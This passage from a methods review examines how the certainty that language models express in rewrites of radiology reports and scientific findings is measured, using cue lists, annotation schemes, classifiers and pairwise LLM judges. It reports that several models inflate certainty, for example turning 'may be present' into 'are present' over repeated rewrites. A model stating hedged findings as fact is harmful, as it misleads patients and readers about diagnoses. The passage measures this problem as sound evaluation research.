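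*a* = *i* + (1 − *i*)(1 − *r*).

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − *a* = (1 − *i*)*r*, and so

*i* = 1 − (1 − *a*) ÷ *r*.

With an apparent rate of 42 per cent, the true rate depends heavily on *r*:

| Share of surviving hedges recognised (*r*) | True inflation rate (*i*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 42% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 80% | 27.5% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 60% | 3% |

These values of *r* are assumptions, because Du and colleagues did not measure *r*. It cannot be below 58 per cent, because the true rate would then be negative. The same formula covers reworded negations if *r* is the share of all surviving cues, both hedges and negations, that the detector recognises.

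A detector that misses a fifth of the hedges that survive a rewrite would be acceptable by this field's standards. Morante and Daelemans's classifier missed about the same share in the kind of text it was trained on, and far more in radiology reports. Using a list of clinicians' phrases to check text that a model writes for patients involves a similar change of genre.

This also complicates comparisons between tasks. Patient versions had higher certainty assertion rates than summaries for all three models, and Du and colleagues conclude that patient versions are more vulnerable to distortion. But summaries for clinicians keep more clinical phrases, so the list probably matches more of their hedges. If *r* were 0.8 for summaries and 0.75 for patient versions, Claude's rates of 42 and 45 per cent would both correspond to a true rate of about 27 per cent.

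The benefit of the guarded prompt is uncertain for the same reason. The prompt asks the model to stay close to the source, and a model that copies the doctor's own hedges will use phrases that are on the list. Du and colleagues compared each rewrite with its source using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and scores were higher under the guarded prompt for every model and task. Suppose *r* was 0.7 for Claude's summaries under the plain prompt and 0.9 under the guarded one. The apparent rate would fall from 42 to 25 per cent even if the true rate fell only from 17 to 16. The guarded prompt probably did reduce inflation, since it explicitly forbids it, but the size of the reduction is unknown until someone measures *r* under both prompts.

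Detectors also make the opposite mistake. If a rewrite states a condition flatly but has a hedge nearby that belongs to something else, the program may credit the condition with that hedge and miss the inflation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that allows for both kinds of error. It comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the notation used here, with *s* as the share of true flat assertions that the detector labels correctly, it is

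*i* = (*a* + *r* − 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1).

If *s* is 1, this reduces to the simpler formula. With *a* at 0.42, *r* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.9, the true rate is about 31 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent under the simpler formula.

To estimate *r*, someone has to read a sample of rewrites, find the hedges that survived and count how many the detector recognised. If it recognised 80 out of 100, the estimate would be 0.8, with some sampling error. Claude's summaries retained about 5,000 pairs. With that many pairs and *s* equal to 1, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95 per cent interval for the true rate of roughly 20 to 35 per cent. Almost all of the interval's width comes from the 100 hand-checked hedges, so labelling more hedges would narrow it far more than running the detector on more documents.

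### Counting hedges where doctors correct the model

Cue lists can also show how doctors edit a model's wording. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. If the drafts sounded too certain, doctors would presumably put hedges back before signing.

Zhou and colleagues used a list of 536 terms to compare 62,811 draft sections from University of California clinics with the final versions. Their main analysis covered passages that a doctor had reworded. In these passages, doctors added hedges where the draft had none in 4,803 sections and removed all the hedges in 3,135. The researchers conclude that doctors more often make the text less certain than more certain.

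The study compares raw counts, but the doctors' versions were also longer. The reworded passages averaged 3.8 words per section before editing and 5.45 after. Dividing hedges by words gives about 2.9 hedges per 100 words in the drafts' passages, 3.0 in the doctors' replacements, and 3.1 in entirely new sentences that doctors added. By this measure, doctors hedged at almost the same rate as the software, and most of the extra hedges came with extra words.

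Another problem is that the list counts "or" and "if" as hedges. At least one of these words appears in eight of the ten most common substitutions, such as "or" replaced by "if". But "if" often marks a hypothetical condition rather than a doubtful one. Zhou and colleagues do not report checking how often the terms their program found were actually hedges.

The most common substitution was "likely" to "possibly", which doctors made 71 times. An audit should detect this change in certainty. But the scoring gave each term one of only three values (more certain, neutral or more uncertain), and "likely" counted as uncertain. "Possibly" almost certainly did too, in which case the substitution scored zero.

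## Where do the annotation schemes fail on generated text?

A longer cue list would fix some of the errors described so far. Others come from the annotation rules, which researchers wrote for doctors' notes and scientific papers. Annotators following these rules leave plain statements and emphatic wording unmarked, and they cannot record a claim that a rewrite has dropped.

It seems that no study has asked people to label model output under the BioScope or i2b2 guidelines, so nobody knows how often each failure occurs. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to explain each of two possible answers to questions such as what made a balloon expand. A trained classifier then sorted the hedges into categories from the CoNLL-2010 contest. "Epistemic" hedges mark something unknown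 ("the blocks may fall"), "doxastic" ones report a belief ("the child believed the blocks would fall"), and "conditional" ones depend on something else happening. Epistemic hedges were the most common for all three models.

Dalal and colleagues do not report checking these labels by hand, so the result can't show where the categories fail. Their prompt also influenced the hedging by requiring each step to be an if-then rule, which encourages conditional wording. Its worked example ends with one hedge for the right answer ("may have felt upset or angry") and two for the wrong one ("may have felt" and "could have led"). The models also hedged more when explaining wrong answers, and some of that may be imitation of the example.

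The table lists the main failures. "Documented" means published model output shows the problem. "Inferred" means the problem follows from the rules, but the example sentences are invented or come from researchers' instructions to a model.

| Failure | Evidence in generated text | Would a longer cue list help? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements count as fact | Documented | No |
| Boosters have no label | Inferred | Only a separate list of boosters |
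| Clinical lists lack conversational hedges | Documented, in models told to hedge | Yes |
| A disclaimer covers a whole answer | Inferred | It would find the disclaimer but not the claims it affects |
| The doubt belongs to someone else | Inferred | No |
| Politeness looks like doubt | Inferred | No, it would add false matches |
| Claims disappear | Documented | No |

### The example rewrite, annotated

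The invented radiology sentence and its rewrite show several of these problems together.

> Source: "Opacity at the left base may represent atelectasis; pneumonia cannot be excluded."
>
> Rewrite: "You have a partly collapsed area in your left lung, and the doctors have not ruled out pneumonia."

Here is how different readers and programs would probably label the rewrite:

| Reader or program | Partly collapsed area | Pneumonia |
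|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader | Fact | Possible |
| Annotator using BioScope's rules | No mark | Speculation, with the cue "not ruled out" |
| Annotator using i2b2's rules | Present | Possible |
| Program in which "ruled out" negates what comes before it | Absent | Present |
| Program in which "ruled out" negates what comes after it | Present | Absent |
| Program whose list lacks "ruled out" | Present | Present |

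The human annotators should manage well, because "not ruled out" works the same way as "cannot be excluded".

The programs mislabel the pneumonia in every case. The worst result comes from treating "ruled out" as a phrase that follows the condition ("pneumonia was ruled out"), as ConText's Dutch version does. The phrase's scope then extends back over the collapsed area, so the program would incorrectly mark the collapse as absent and incorrectly leave the pneumonia as present.

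Adding "not ruled out" to the list as a sign of possibility would correct the reading of this sentence if the program uses the longest match, but it would not help with "the doctors haven't been able to rule out pneumonia". The full cue list that Du and colleagues published would match "rule out" there and treat pneumonia as something mentioned only as a condition to check for.

Even with correct labels on the rewrite, an auditor would miss the inflation unless they recognised that "atelectasis" and "partly collapsed area" refer to the same condition. The rewrite also omits the opacity, which the source states as a fact, and mentions only the condition that might explain it.

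### Plain statements

BioScope's annotators consider only sentences that contain speculation or negation. Vincze and colleagues suggest that a program looking for true assertions can delete the words inside every detected scope, which treats the remaining text as fact. This is a sensible default for hospital records, because a doctor who writes "the patient has pneumonia" has usually examined the patient and is answerable for the statement. A language model that writes the same sentence has not examined anyone and is not answerable for it.

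*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* gives an example in which GPT-5 answered a science question with "It begins at the stomach, specifically at the pylorus leading into the duodenum." The answer contains no hedge, although the prompt told the model to express its uncertainty in words. The model's internal confidence was 0.80, roughly what would result if 4 of 20 repeated answers contradicted the sentence.

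On that set of questions, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average internal confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for sentences containing "most likely". A missing hedge therefore did not indicate higher internal confidence in GPT-5. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, averaged 0.99 for unhedged sentences and 0.96 for those with "likely", which is the expected order.

The default does less harm if the auditor is measuring only expressed certainty, because readers would take GPT-5's sentence as close to certain. It misleads an auditor who also assumes that unmarked sentences are well supported.

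### Boosters

Neither BioScope nor the six i2b2 labels that Kocaman and colleagues tested record emphasis. If a model changes "the scan shows pneumonia" to "the scan clearly proves you have pneumonia", an audit based on either scheme would not detect the change.

A list of boosters would help, but many boosters also appear in hedges. "There is no clear sign of pneumonia" is weaker than "there is no pneumonia", because "no clear sign" allows for an unclear one. Du and colleagues' list would match "no" in both sentences and label pneumonia as certainly absent. A program that also counted "clear" as a booster would make the error worse by scoring the weaker sentence as stronger.

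Phrases about the speaker's own certainty cause similar trouble. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am reasonably certain" before naming the diaphragm as the main muscle that inflates the lungs. Although the phrase contains "certain", many readers would find the sentence less certain with it than without it.

Deleting the phrase would make the claim firmer, even though a booster list would record the loss of a booster.

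The instructions for finding hedges in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* include a difficult example, "I'm almost certain I'm wrong", in which "almost certain" strengthens the doubt. They also list "it's clear that" and "I know for a fact" among the hedges to extract. This suited the researchers, who wanted every expression of confidence, high or low, but anyone who reused the instructions to count hedges would count these expressions of certainty as doubt.

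How often models write boosters is a separate question, and the handful of outputs printed in that study contain no clear case.

### Conversational hedges

BioScope's rules can be applied to conversational hedges. Annotators mark any phrase that expresses doubt, even in a sentence with no biomedical terms, so they would probably mark "I'm not completely sure". The cue lists and trained programs cover such hedges less well because they are based on what radiologists and biologists wrote. For example, no phrase on Du and colleagues' full list contains the word "I".

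GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B produced several such hedges when answering factual questions:

| Model's wording | Clinical cue it contains |
|---|---|
| "George Martin, as far as I know." | None |
| "I'm not completely sure, but …" | None |
| "To the best of my knowledge, there is no widely recognized film …" | "no", a cue for certain absence |

A clinical list would classify the last example as a firm denial, although the model had hedged by limiting the statement to its own knowledge and its internal confidence was only 0.56.

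The researchers had told the models to hedge, so these examples show which phrases models use but not how often they use them unprompted. The phrases "sounds familiar" and "couldn't verify" have weaker support because they appear in the researchers' instructions for extracting and grouping hedges, not in the printed outputs.

Missing phrases are the easiest failure to repair. An auditor can collect them from a sample of model output and add them to the scheme. Grading how certain each phrase sounds is harder, because the published surveys asked radiologists about radiologists' phrases. Someone would have to ask readers whether "as far as I know" sounds more or less certain than "probably".

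### Disclaimers about a whole answer

A BioScope scope ends with the clause or the sentence. Chatbots can put their doubt in one sentence and their claims in others, as in this invented answer:

> "I can't see your scan, so I can't verify any of this. The patch on your lung is a partial collapse. It is not an infection. It will clear within a few weeks."

An annotator following BioScope's rules would mark the opening sentence and the denial of infection, and leave the other two sentences unmarked. A reader might discount all three medical claims because of the opening sentence, or might ignore that sentence as boilerplate.

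The score depends heavily on whether a disclaimer hedges only its own sentence or everything after it. If an answer has one disclaimer followed by nine unhedged claims, 10 per cent of its sentences are hedged under the first rule, while all nine claims are hedged under the second. The schemes offer no way to choose between these rules, and the right choice depends on how readers treat disclaimers.

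A program that processes only the text near each claim would miss a disclaimer at the top of a long answer. Kocaman and colleagues, for example, gave their fine-tuned language model only two sentences on either side of the target.

The evidence that models write such disclaimers is again indirect. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* includes four versions of "may not have up-to-date information" in its instructions for grouping hedges. It also calculates confidence sentence by sentence, so a disclaimer in a separate sentence would count only towards that sentence.

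Prompts can also affect how many disclaimers a model writes. Du and colleagues' guarded prompt, unlike their plain one, told models to output only the rewritten text, which discourages any comment outside it. An audit that counted disclaimers might therefore find fewer under the guarded prompt, even though that prompt was designed to protect uncertainty.

### Whose doubt it is

The assertion labels described in *Assertion Detection in Clinical Natural Language Processing using Large Language Models* (Ji, 2024) record how certain a condition is, whether it is current or past, and whether it belongs to the patient or a relative, but they don't record who is uncertain about it.

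The i2b2 rules give each condition one label, so they cannot separate the generated text's own doubt from doubt it attributes to someone else. "Pneumonia is possible" and "The radiologist thought pneumonia was possible" would both get the label "possible", but the second is a firm report of the radiologist's doubt. In "The radiologist thought pneumonia was possible, but the later scan rules it out", one label cannot record both the radiologist's opinion and the text's own conclusion that pneumonia is ruled out.

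How much it matters whether a hedge reflects the source's doubt or the model's depends on the audit. When a model rewrites a note, the goal is to keep the radiologist's doubt, and attributing it to "the doctors" may do little harm. The distinction matters more when a model answers a question from published research. A summary of ten cautious papers could contain a hedge in every sentence without expressing any doubt about what the papers said. Counting those hedges as the model's own would make it look more tentative than it was.

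The doxastic category that Dalal and colleagues used comes closer, since it covers beliefs that the writer attributes to others, but it does not show whether the writer shares them. Ningrum and colleagues' label for who is uncertain would be a reasonable starting point for generated text, with "source" and "model" as its values.

Some newer methods leave out attributed statements by design. The extraction instructions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tell the model to skip phrases such as "most biographical accounts indicate", because the researchers wanted hedges that would fit a sentence on any topic. An auditor who used those instructions would miss the phrases that show where a claim came from.

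### Politeness and advice

People also use hedging words to soften a suggestion. A prompt in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) gives the example "I think maybe you could try an approach like that" and labels "I think" and "maybe" as hedges. A speaker might use these same words because they are unsure the approach will work, or just to avoid giving an order.

A letter to a patient can easily contain advice such as "you may want to rest for a few days". Because this is advice, it expresses no level of certainty for an audit to score. An audit that uses a cue list containing "may" would still count it as speculation.

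Counting hedges can miss inflated confidence. Suppose a model changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" and adds "you may want to rest". Both versions contain one hedge, so the count stays the same even though the diagnosis is now stated as fact.

Advice about a condition causes a different mistake. Du and colleagues' list includes "watch for" and "monitor for" as signs that a condition is only something to check for. If a letter says "you have pneumonia" and later "watch for pneumonia symptoms getting worse", a program could attach the weaker label to a diagnosis the letter states plainly. The i2b2 label "hypothetical" does not apply to "you may want to rest", which mentions no condition.

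Apparently no one has published counts of how often models hedge out of politeness. But Du and colleagues' prompt for patient versions specifies a "respectful, calm, and supportive" tone, which would encourage such hedging. An auditor would have to separate claims from advice before looking for hedges.

### Missing claims

BioScope and i2b2 have no label for an omitted claim, because annotators label what a text contains. Suppose a model rewrites the radiology sentence as "The scan shows a pale patch at the base of your left lung." This sentence is accurate and has the right level of certainty, but it omits both possible diagnoses. The change in certainty, δ, doesn't capture the omission either, because it is undefined for a claim that appears in only one of the texts.

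Leaving out claims can make a document sound more certain even if the remaining claims keep their wording. If a note has ten claims, five of them hedged, and a summary keeps four firm claims and one hedged one, the hedged share falls from 50 to 20 per cent, but δ is zero for all five remaining claims.

Du and colleagues' figures for missing conditions can't show how often this happens, because some of those conditions may survive in other words.

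*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) provides clearer evidence of omission. They tested whether a language model could still recognise misleading medical videos from transcripts shortened in an earlier step. They used 74 Japanese YouTube videos, 64 misleading and 10 valid.

One shortening method used a language model to pick out the medical and health-related sentences and keep their original wording. A researcher marked these sentences by hand for eight videos and found 845. The model missed 653 of them, or 77 per cent. Only one person did the marking, but the loss is too large for a few disputed sentences to explain.

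Shortening the transcripts did not significantly change the rate of hedging words, so a hedge count would not have revealed that most of the medical content was missing. The classifying model labeled 1 of the 64 misleading videos as valid when given full transcripts, and 9 when given the selected sentences.

### What a count of hedging words can show

Counting words requires no scopes or labels for individual claims, so researchers can use it on very large collections. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) counted words in the abstracts of 44,946 machine-learning papers from four conferences, comparing the 16,754 submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the 28,192 submitted afterwards.

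The list has ten hedges: "may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely". Their rate fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, or about 23 per cent. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate", "prove" and "show" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25. Hedging fell at both conferences that had papers from both periods, so a different mix of conferences does not explain the drop.

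The fall is small in absolute terms, at about one listed hedge for every 13 abstracts. Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, which works out at about one listed hedge for every three abstracts before ChatGPT and one for every four afterwards.

Jang and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with language models removing caution from scientific writing. They do not know which authors used a model, but they cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5 per cent of computer-science abstracts by September 2024. As a rough check, the other 77.5 per cent would contribute 0.775 × 1.88, or 1.46, to the overall rate if they still had 1.88 hedges per 1,000 words. That is slightly more than the 1.45 observed, so the modified abstracts would have to contain no listed hedges.

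Either models modified a much larger share of these particular abstracts, especially by 2025, or something else also reduced hedging. Machine-learning research changed considerably over the period, and Jang and colleagues did not control for topic.

They argue that a change in research norms would have increased assertive language too. But their assertive list includes "achieve" and "outperform", which mostly report results and indicate little about the writer's commitment. It omits "reveal", although the phrase "analysis reveals that" became 3.8 times as common in the later abstracts. The flat rate for assertive words is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

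The hedge list has the opposite problem of counting words that are not hedges. Vincze and colleagues give the example of insect larvae that "appear" two days after their siblings, where the word means "emerge". Some of these errors are tolerable in a count across thousands of abstracts if they are equally common in both periods, but nobody has checked whether they are.

Wake and colleagues used a stronger design for studying how models change a text, because they compared each shortened transcript with its own original. When a model summarised the transcripts, conversational hedges such as "kamo" ("might") became less frequent and formal ones such as "osoraku" ("probably") became more frequent. When a program retrieved relevant passages instead, conversational hedges also became less frequent, but the frequency of formal ones did not change significantly.

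Some of the lost conversational hedges may have expressed little doubt. The list includes "nanka" ("kind of"), which Japanese speakers often use as a filler. Wake and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully examine how each expression was used in context.

A higher rate of formal hedges does not mean that the summaries preserved formal doubt, either. Suppose a 10,000-word transcript contains 40 formal hedges and its 500-word summary contains 3. The rate rises from 4 to 6 per 1,000 words, even though 37 hedges are gone. The rate does not show whether the summary omitted the claims those hedges qualified or stated them as facts.

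Wake and colleagues also counted words from a psychology dictionary with separate categories for tentative and certain language. Both categories became less frequent in the summaries. Someone who counted only the tentative words would conclude that summarising had made the text more certain, while counting only the certain words would lead to the opposite conclusion.

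## Do trained classifiers or language-model judges measure certainty better than cue lists?

A cue list detects only the phrases on it. A classifier trained on people's ratings can use the whole sentence, and Pei and Jurgens found that theirs matched human certainty ratings better than a count of hedges did. But such classifiers mostly miss cases where a rewrite strengthens a claim. A language-model judge that compares the source with the rewrite detects strengthening much better, although it also reports small differences that many readers would not notice.

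### Classifiers outside scientific writing

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier trained on one kind of writing works on another. They collected 800 texts from five sources, and 14 people rated how assertive the texts sounded, from 0 to 10. Each rater's scores correlated with the average at about 0.7.

The researchers then trained models on four sources and tested them on the fifth, but they used Pei and Jurgens's classifier as published. The table gives the errors. The Llama results come from a follow-up in March 2025.

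| Test texts | Pei and Jurgens's classifier | GPT-4o, prompted | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings | 0.83 | 1.42 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Persuasive arguments | 1.91 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Newspaper comments | 1.92 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Reddit debates | 2.31 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Explanations written by a model | 1.56 | 1.90 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
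| Average | 1.71 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

The error is the average squared difference between predicted and human scores, after rescaling. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the same mean, the error equals 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is their correlation. An error of 0 means perfect agreement, and 2 means no correlation. By that conversion, Pei and Jurgens's classifier has a correlation of about 0.58 on scientific findings and less than 0.05 on persuasive arguments and newspaper comments. Its score on scientific findings is inflated because those texts come from its training dataset.

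The conversion is only a rough guide. When Ghafouri and colleagues trained the same classifier further on the other four sources, its error on Reddit debates was 4.26, above the formula's maximum of 4. The extra training raised its average error from 1.71 to 2.35.

Ghafouri and colleagues say that their fine-tuned GPT-4o cuts the error of earlier methods by more than half, a figure from a test in which the training data included all five sources. On unseen sources, the average error fell by 37 per cent, and the older classifier did better on scientific findings. The 37 per cent figure is the relevant one for auditing patient letters, because none of the five sources is clinical.

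Prompting alone can do about as well as training. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested eight prompted models on the same 800 texts. The lowest error was 0.64, compared with about 0.72 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, but it was selected from eight models, each at the best of three settings. Newer models were not better judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rank correlation with human ratings (0.66), and the later Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest (0.48).

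#### A survey of 467 readers

Ghafouri and colleagues also checked their fine-tuned GPT-4o against 467 Americans, who each rated four explanations of why a political statement was true or false. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and GPT-4o then produced a less assertive and a more assertive version of each.

The predicted scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings overall, but only 0.05 within the less assertive versions. The correlation was 0.40 in the middle group and 0.37 among the more assertive versions.

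Much of the overall figure therefore reflects how well the model tells the three groups apart. Correlations usually shrink within a group because the texts are more alike, but here the correlation almost disappeared among the less assertive texts and remained in the other two groups. The published p-values imply about 80 explanations per group, so the true correlation among the less assertive texts could be as high as about 0.26. Even that would be a poor basis for an audit of hedging, which has to distinguish one tentative statement from another.

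### Why classifiers miss strengthened claims

Belem and colleagues tested classifiers on scientific findings paired with edited versions. They had two language models edit each of 400 findings to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, changing as few words as possible. After removing faulty edits, they had 786 strengthened and 790 weakened versions. A typical strengthening edit changed two words, such as adding "clearly" or replacing "suggests" with "demonstrates".

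Belem and colleagues trained one of the classifiers on ratings that Wührl and colleagues had collected, because the original classifier was not public. It estimates the probability that a sentence is uncertain, somewhat certain or certain, and chose the right category 61 per cent of the time. The researchers picked it from 80 versions by its performance on the test set that produced this figure, so its accuracy on new sentences is probably a little lower.

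Each sentence's score was the probability of "certain" minus the probability of "uncertain". The score runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible change is 2. The median change was −1.03 for weakened sentences but only 0.04 for strengthened ones.

Pei and Jurgens's classifiers had the same weakness. One of their sentence pairs shows why:

| Version | Wording | Probability of "certain" |
|---|---|---|
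| Original | "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis in SMA." | 0.997 |
| Strengthened | The same, with "strongly support" in place of "suggested" | 0.999 |

(SMA is spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.) The probability cannot go above 1, so from 0.997 even the most confident rewrite could raise it by only 0.003. Belem and colleagues call this *saturation*.

This happens because the score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence belongs in the "certain" category, but an auditor is using it as if it measured how certain the sentence sounds. Training rewards a classifier for choosing the right category and does little to make it separate a firm sentence from a firmer one when both have the same label. The original score in this pair is also questionable, since "suggested" is a hedge.

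Converting the probabilities to odds might recover some of the lost difference. A probability of 0.997 corresponds to odds of about 330 to 1, and 0.999 to about 1,000 to 1, so the odds tripled. But Belem and colleagues compared only probabilities, and differences between probabilities this close to 1 may be mostly noise.

A language model can also fail to distinguish an original text from its edited version when it scores one text at a time. Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to rate sentences from 0 to 1. It often gave both versions the same score, and the median change was about zero.

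### Comparing two texts directly

The same small model did much better when it saw both versions together. It picked the more certain text in 69 of 100 strengthened pairs and 52 of 100 weakened ones. This is good evidence that comparing the two versions helps.

For the main study, Belem and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-5.4 mini, as follows:

1. The judge receives the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which.
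2. It reads two worked examples, reasons about what makes each text sound certain, and chooses one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.
3. The researchers swap the texts and ask again, because language models can favour a text for its position.
4. If both answers favour the same text, the researchers keep the weaker of the two. If the answers favour different texts, they count the pair as a tie.
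5. They convert the result to a number from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

The judge therefore estimates the change in certainty, δ, without scoring either text first. δ gives the direction and rough size of the change on an ordered scale, so a δ of 2 does not mean twice as much inflation as a δ of 1.

#### How well it detects known changes

An earlier version of the judge, with three possible answers and no worked examples, gave these results on 100 pairs of each kind:

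| Edited version | Judged more certain | Judged less certain | Tie | Answer depended on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Equally certain | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

The judge almost never reversed the direction of a real change. Its weakness was reporting changes in pairs that were meant to be equal. Having it reason before answering raised detection by 11 pairs in each of the top two rows, but reduced the ties in the bottom row from 73 to 62. It often described a difference as minimal in its explanation and then chose one text anyway.

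Some of those "equal" pairs may differ slightly. Three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their kappa was about 0.74 for strengthened and weakened pairs but only 0.22 for equal ones.

When order-dependent answers count as ties, 13 of the 100 equal pairs would still be false alarms, 9 for inflation and 4 for deflation. That is too few to establish a bias, but the imbalance is as large as most of those the study reports for language models. A larger set of equal pairs would show how much of the reported inflation comes from the judge.

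In the actual rewrites, the answer depended on the order of the two texts for 7 to 13 per cent of scientific paraphrases and 10 to 18 per cent of news versions. Belem and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to settle these pairs. It labelled half of them ties, 11 per cent deflation and 4 per cent inflation, and gave no consistent answer for about a third. Counting all these pairs as ties therefore hides slightly more deflation than inflation, but changes any published rate by at most about two percentage points.

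#### How well it matches readers

The researchers checked the judge against 129 participants, who each compared 20 pairs of scientific texts from a set of 240. Agreement among the participants was low (the alpha of about 0.25 mentioned earlier). It might be even lower among ordinary readers, because participants had to give the majority answer on at least four of five practice questions to continue.

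The researchers compared each person's answers with the average answer of everyone else. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two raters put items in the same order. The average person scored 0.34, the judge 0.47 and the retrained classifier about 0.31.

The judge is therefore a better guide to the typical reader than one randomly chosen person, but that is easy to achieve when people agree so little. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.47 would mean that the judge and the readers ordered about three-quarters of all pairs the same way.

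Language models' certainty ratings match people's more closely when the texts cover a wide range of certainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of hedged statements with human confidence ratings. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that a group of language models reproduced those ratings with a tau of 0.69 and a rank correlation of 0.85. Telling "almost certain" from "doubtful" is easier than comparing the certainty of a sentence and its paraphrase, so a judge that passes the easier test could still fail on subtle rewrites.

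The human check also left out radiology. Two examples that Belem and colleagues publish suggest why it would be useful there:

- A report says "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size", and the rewrite says "The heart is a normal size." The judge rated the rewrite clearly more certain, which seems right. The classifier saw no change.
- A report says that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite says it is "difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid". The judge again rated the rewrite clearly more certain, but many readers would find it at least as doubtful as the original.

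Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who can we trust?* that the performance of language-model judges varies substantially between tasks, so success on scientific findings does not guarantee success on X-ray reports. They propose combining several judges and weighting each by its reliability, estimated from the judges' comparisons alone. This could help an auditor who has no human labels, but it would not reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

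### How often models change the certainty of a sentence

Belem and colleagues applied the judge to rewrites by five models. The sources were 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. A classifier had rated half of the X-ray sentences as uncertain and half as certain. The models paraphrased every sentence, and also rewrote the scientific findings for the *New York Times* and the X-ray sentences for patients.

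The table shows the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed in either direction. The last two columns show the ratio of inflated to deflated rewrites.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, patient version | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
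| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of these changes are small. Counting only the "clearly" answers lowers the rates for news rewriting from 44–75 per cent to 4–16 per cent, though four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. Individual readers disagree most on judgments like "slightly more certain", so the stricter rates are a safer estimate of how many changes a reader would notice.

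Changes were less common in radiology. Belem and colleagues suggest that models have learned familiar phrasings for scientific claims but have no prior information about a particular patient. Another possible explanation is that the prompt for scientific paraphrases, unlike the one for X-ray paraphrases, included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source. Having to replace the wording gives a model more chances to change the certainty.

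The prompts may also explain why four of the five models changed certainty less in patient versions than in paraphrases. Only the patient prompt told models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

#### Inflation and its exceptions

Most models inflated more often than they deflated. However, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced on science, and Llama deflated X-ray sentences more often than it inflated them.

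How far a sentence's certainty can rise or fall depends on where it starts, so the researchers also used the judge to rank the sources by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. In radiology, models strengthened 25 to 30 per cent of the least certain sentences and weakened fewer than 16 per cent of the most certain ones, with Llama again an exception. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened at least half of the least certain findings. Because the two groups are the same size, the limits of the scale do not explain the imbalance.

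Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty, partly because dropping a word like "may" makes a sentence both shorter and more certain. But length doesn't explain all of the inflation, since several models still strengthened about half of the findings in news versions that were within one word of the source's length.

Journalistic style may contribute too. The judge found a change in 23.9 per cent of human-written news versions of the same findings, well below the models' rates. The human writers had different instructions and may have known more about the research, so the comparison is not controlled.

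#### Repeated rewriting

Text can pass through a language model more than once, as when one program summarises a report and another simplifies the summary. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions. They compared each version with the original.

Most of the change in science came in the first rewrite, but inflation kept accumulating in radiology. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20 per cent of the sentences after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five, while deflation stayed nearly flat for all the models. In one example, the wording changed from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" to effusions that "may be present", and finally to effusions that "are present".

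The X-ray sentences had about three times as many uncertainty markers per word as the scientific findings, so they had more uncertainty to lose. The researchers consider this only a possible explanation because the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

#### Larger models

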